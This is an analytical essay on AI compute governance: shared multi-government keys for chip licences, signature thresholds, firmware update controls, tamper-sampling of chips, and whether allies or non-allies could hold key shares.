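If each holder again has an independent 10% chance of making the wrong decision, the two designs give opposite results:

| Signatures required | Chance of a wrongful stop command | Chance of a wrongful refusal to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any two | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| Any three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any four | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

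The top left figure is higher than the 10% for a single American key because any of the five governments could make the mistake. The bottom right figure would apply even if no government had bad intentions, since an unavailable holder has the same effect on a renewal as one that refuses.

If chips need approval from every government in a group to keep running, any one government can disable them by withholding it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* overlooks this when it suggests that requiring approval from all or most of a group of governments could reduce any single party's power to disable chips. The suggestion is correct when the approval is for an order to stop the chips.

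Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this and propose that a licence signed by any one of several major states could be enough, so that those states would all have to agree before anyone's chips stopped. The EU body could then keep a French laboratory running against the wishes of the other four. But any of the five could also keep smuggled chips running, by mistake or on purpose. On the same 10% assumption, there would be a 41% chance that at least one holder wrongly licensed a smuggler.

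Requiring signatures from two of the five keyholders for each licence renewal would be a reasonable compromise for allies. Washington and two governments that sided with it could not shut down a country's chips, because the other two could still renew the licences. A smuggler would have to deceive two governments to get a licence renewed.

Another option, described by Aarne and Petrie, is for licences to come from the government of the jurisdiction where the chip is meant to operate. A chip in Munich would then need only the EU body's signature, and Washington would have to trust that body to stop renewing licences for chips that went missing. One way to build this would be to use different licensing keys for different batches of chips, which Petrie proposes in order to limit the damage from a theft. However, a German company could not sell its used accelerators to a Japanese one unless the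 two authorities had an arrangement for the licences.

Petrie and colleagues would also soften the effect of a lapsed licence by guaranteeing each chip a minimum amount of computing that nobody can revoke. The guarantee might cover small clusters, or specific programs that the authorities had already approved as safe. During a dispute, a Dutch hospital could keep running its diagnostic software, although a laboratory might be unable to train a new model. The guarantee would be hard to build. Its designers could not reliably fix flaws later, because owners would not have to install the fix.

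### What a divided key leaves in American hands

A threshold rule protects only the key it covers. Nvidia would still design the chip and decide which public numbers went into it. If an engineer added another number, openly or not, whoever held the matching key could act without the five governments' approval. A design error that let some work bypass the licence check would be less serious, since it would help smugglers without harming allies.

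Firmware is the more immediate gap. If Nvidia could still use its own signing key to change the licence check, it could bypass the key the governments hold jointly.

Washington would also keep its legal power over companies such as Nvidia, and it would control the American share directly. It could not order an EU body to surrender a share stored in Luxembourg, but it might get one indirectly if the body had stored its share with an American cloud company. American officials could also argue that a European signature needs their permission, since US export controls already cover software keys that unlock controlled chips. The EU body could sign anyway, but its staff might then face sanctions.

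No way of sharing the keys would oblige the United States to sell anyone more chips. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that companies, too, can ration scarce capacity, change their licensing terms or decline to serve a country. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that states may have to accept conditions, such as limits on technological cooperation with China, to keep their access. Washington could give an ally a share of the key and still attach such conditions to the next shipment.

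But refusing to supply new chips takes much longer to have an effect than disabling existing ones. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that a generation of accelerators remains useful for the most advanced work for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. A country that could buy no more chips would have about that long to negotiate or find another supplier, and its existing chips would still handle ordinary uses after that. It would have only a month if its chips ran on 30-day American licences. The extra time is the main thing an ally would gain from joint control.

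### Securing the parts around the key

The governments would also need a say over firmware updates to protect a jointly held licence. The chip could require every update to carry signatures from a minimum number of governments as well as from Nvidia. Nobody can add signers to the checks built into Hopper and Blackwell chips, so allies would have to wait for new chips.

Separate keys for updates and licences would let the governments require a different number of signatures for each. An update can introduce a restriction, so it should need many signatures, perhaps four of five. A licence renewal only lets a chip keep running, so it should need few. With a single key, both would have to use the same threshold, which would leave a serious weakness in one of them.

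A high threshold for updates would slow urgent security fixes. Five governments might take weeks to review a change that Nvidia wanted to release the same day. The group could allow a quicker procedure for fixes that left the licensing code alone, but its experts would still have to confirm that each fix didn't alter that code.

Signing an update is worth little unless the signers know what is in it. Each government would need to get the source code, compile it into firmware on its own machines, and check that the result's hash matches that of Nvidia's file.

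The FlexHEG designs make the guarantee processor open source, possibly using existing projects called OpenTitan and Caliptra. Aarne and Petrie caution that publication may not be enough. Some cryptographers suspect that the US National Security Agency hid a weakness in a published American standard for generating random numbers. Aarne and Petrie suggest that experts from every participating country question the reason for each design choice, or design the parts together from the start.

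The governments would also have to check that factories had built what the designers drew. Aarne and Petrie propose taking about one finished device in every thousand for thorough testing and photographing its circuits in detail. If someone slipped 1,000 altered chips into production, the chance that at least one of them fell into the sample would be

1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 63%

If 100 chips were altered, enough to sabotage one small government data centre, sampling would have less than a 10% chance of detecting the tampering. Sampling is therefore much better at catching large schemes than targeted ones. To make targeting harder, Aarne and Petrie would assign chips to customers at random, so that nobody could steer an altered batch to a chosen ministry.

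If two groups of states did not trust each other's engineers at all, each group could supply its own guarantee processor. The device would work only if the two processors produced matching results, so a backdoor in one would achieve nothing without a matching flaw in the other. As an illustration, Aarne and Petrie think this might raise the security hardware's share of the total cost from 5% to 10%. Each group would also gain another way to stop the device, because it could lock the device by making its processor deliberately return a wrong answer.

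Servers need similar safeguards because some designs would have a chip restrict itself unless it could confirm that it was near a trusted landmark server. The server's operator could then disable the chip by ignoring its requests. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips should trust landmarks belonging to several states and send their requests anonymously, so that an operator could not single out one customer. Putting servers in the host country would help only if they could operate independently, since Washington would still decide if a licence server in Frankfurt forwarded every request there.

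### Would partners block enforcement?

Washington would risk a refusal each time it needed an ally's signature. No government is known to have formally proposed a shared chip key, so the best evidence of how American officials would react to one is their experience with export controls.

CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* argues that the existing multilateral system is too inflexible and slow for the targeted controls the United States has imposed on China. Washington restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, but comparable rules took effect in Japan only in July 2023 and in the Netherlands that September. An eleven-month delay could give smugglers ample time to act. But CSIS also stresses that American strategy depends on allies' help, which limits how far Washington can go alone.

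Fear of Beijing could make partners hesitate. According to an article from the MIT Center for International Studies, some Japanese policymakers and business leaders worried that following Washington's lead would provoke China and harm companies with many Chinese customers. A Japanese official deciding whether to shut down 5,000 smuggled accelerators in Shenzhen would have the same worry. China could also threaten the key holders one at a time, and would need to frighten only enough of them to prevent a quorum.

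The objection is strongest against a stop command that needs many signatures. With expiring licences, delay favours Washington, because a chip stops unless enough governments agree to renew its licence. If renewal needed three of five signatures, Washington could block it as long as two partners also refused or were slow to answer. The group could also agree in advance how to handle the usual cases. For example, a chip that had missed its location checks for 30 days would get no new licence until its operator explained why. A partner that wanted to protect a smuggler would then have to break a written rule, and the others would see that it had if each government signed with its own key.

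Washington currently has no way to stop an accelerator it has already exported, so a shared power to do so would be a gain. A shared power would be slower and less certain than licences Washington issued alone. But allies have little reason to accept such licences, and a control they kept out of their data centres would have no effect there.

A partner might also leave. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that shared export controls can be made robust against a country that later decides to break its commitments. Divided keys are somewhat more robust than promises because a government that left with one share could not sign anything alone, and the others could replace their shares and continue if enough of them remained.

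### Could a non-ally hold a share?

The FlexHEG reports cover rival states as well as allies. Aarne and Petrie discuss an arrangement in which each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing by refusing licences. This power is meant to give a state that is falling behind some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology, though they don't expect the blocs to use it regularly. The arrangement would make sense only if Washington and Beijing both wanted restraint and both put the mechanism in their own chips.

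A Chinese share would fit badly with American export controls, because it would let Beijing vote on whether chips smuggled to its own companies should keep working. One vote in five would not decide the matter, but each holder that signed renewals would probably see how many chips needed them, and perhaps which ones. Japan and Taiwan would then have reason to object to surveillance by China as well as by the United States.

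Countries that are neither rivals nor close allies are more plausible candidates for a share in the key. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates host or plan large data centres, and officials worry about chips being diverted through both. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the Emirates have already accepted conditions of the kind the paper describes, as part of an AI partnership with the United States. A share in the key would give such a country something in return. The risk would be modest under a three-of-five rule, because a dishonest holder would need two accomplices to license a smuggled chip or block the licensing of anyone else's.

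Aarne and Petrie suggest that a group of smaller states could hold one share together, which would give them some influence without making the body unmanageable. But each state would still depend on its neighbours' votes, and South-East Asian governments disagree about China as much as European ones do.

A local veto might suit them better. Malaysia would have no share in the main key, but a stop command for a chip registered in Malaysia would need Malaysia's signature as well as those of three of the five keyholders. This would protect Malaysian data centres from a foreign shutdown. The veto could lapse whenever a chip failed to prove that it was still in the region, so that it wouldn't protect smugglers. Timing checks can't reliably distinguish Johor Bahru from Singapore, so Malaysia and Singapore would have to agree on a common zone.
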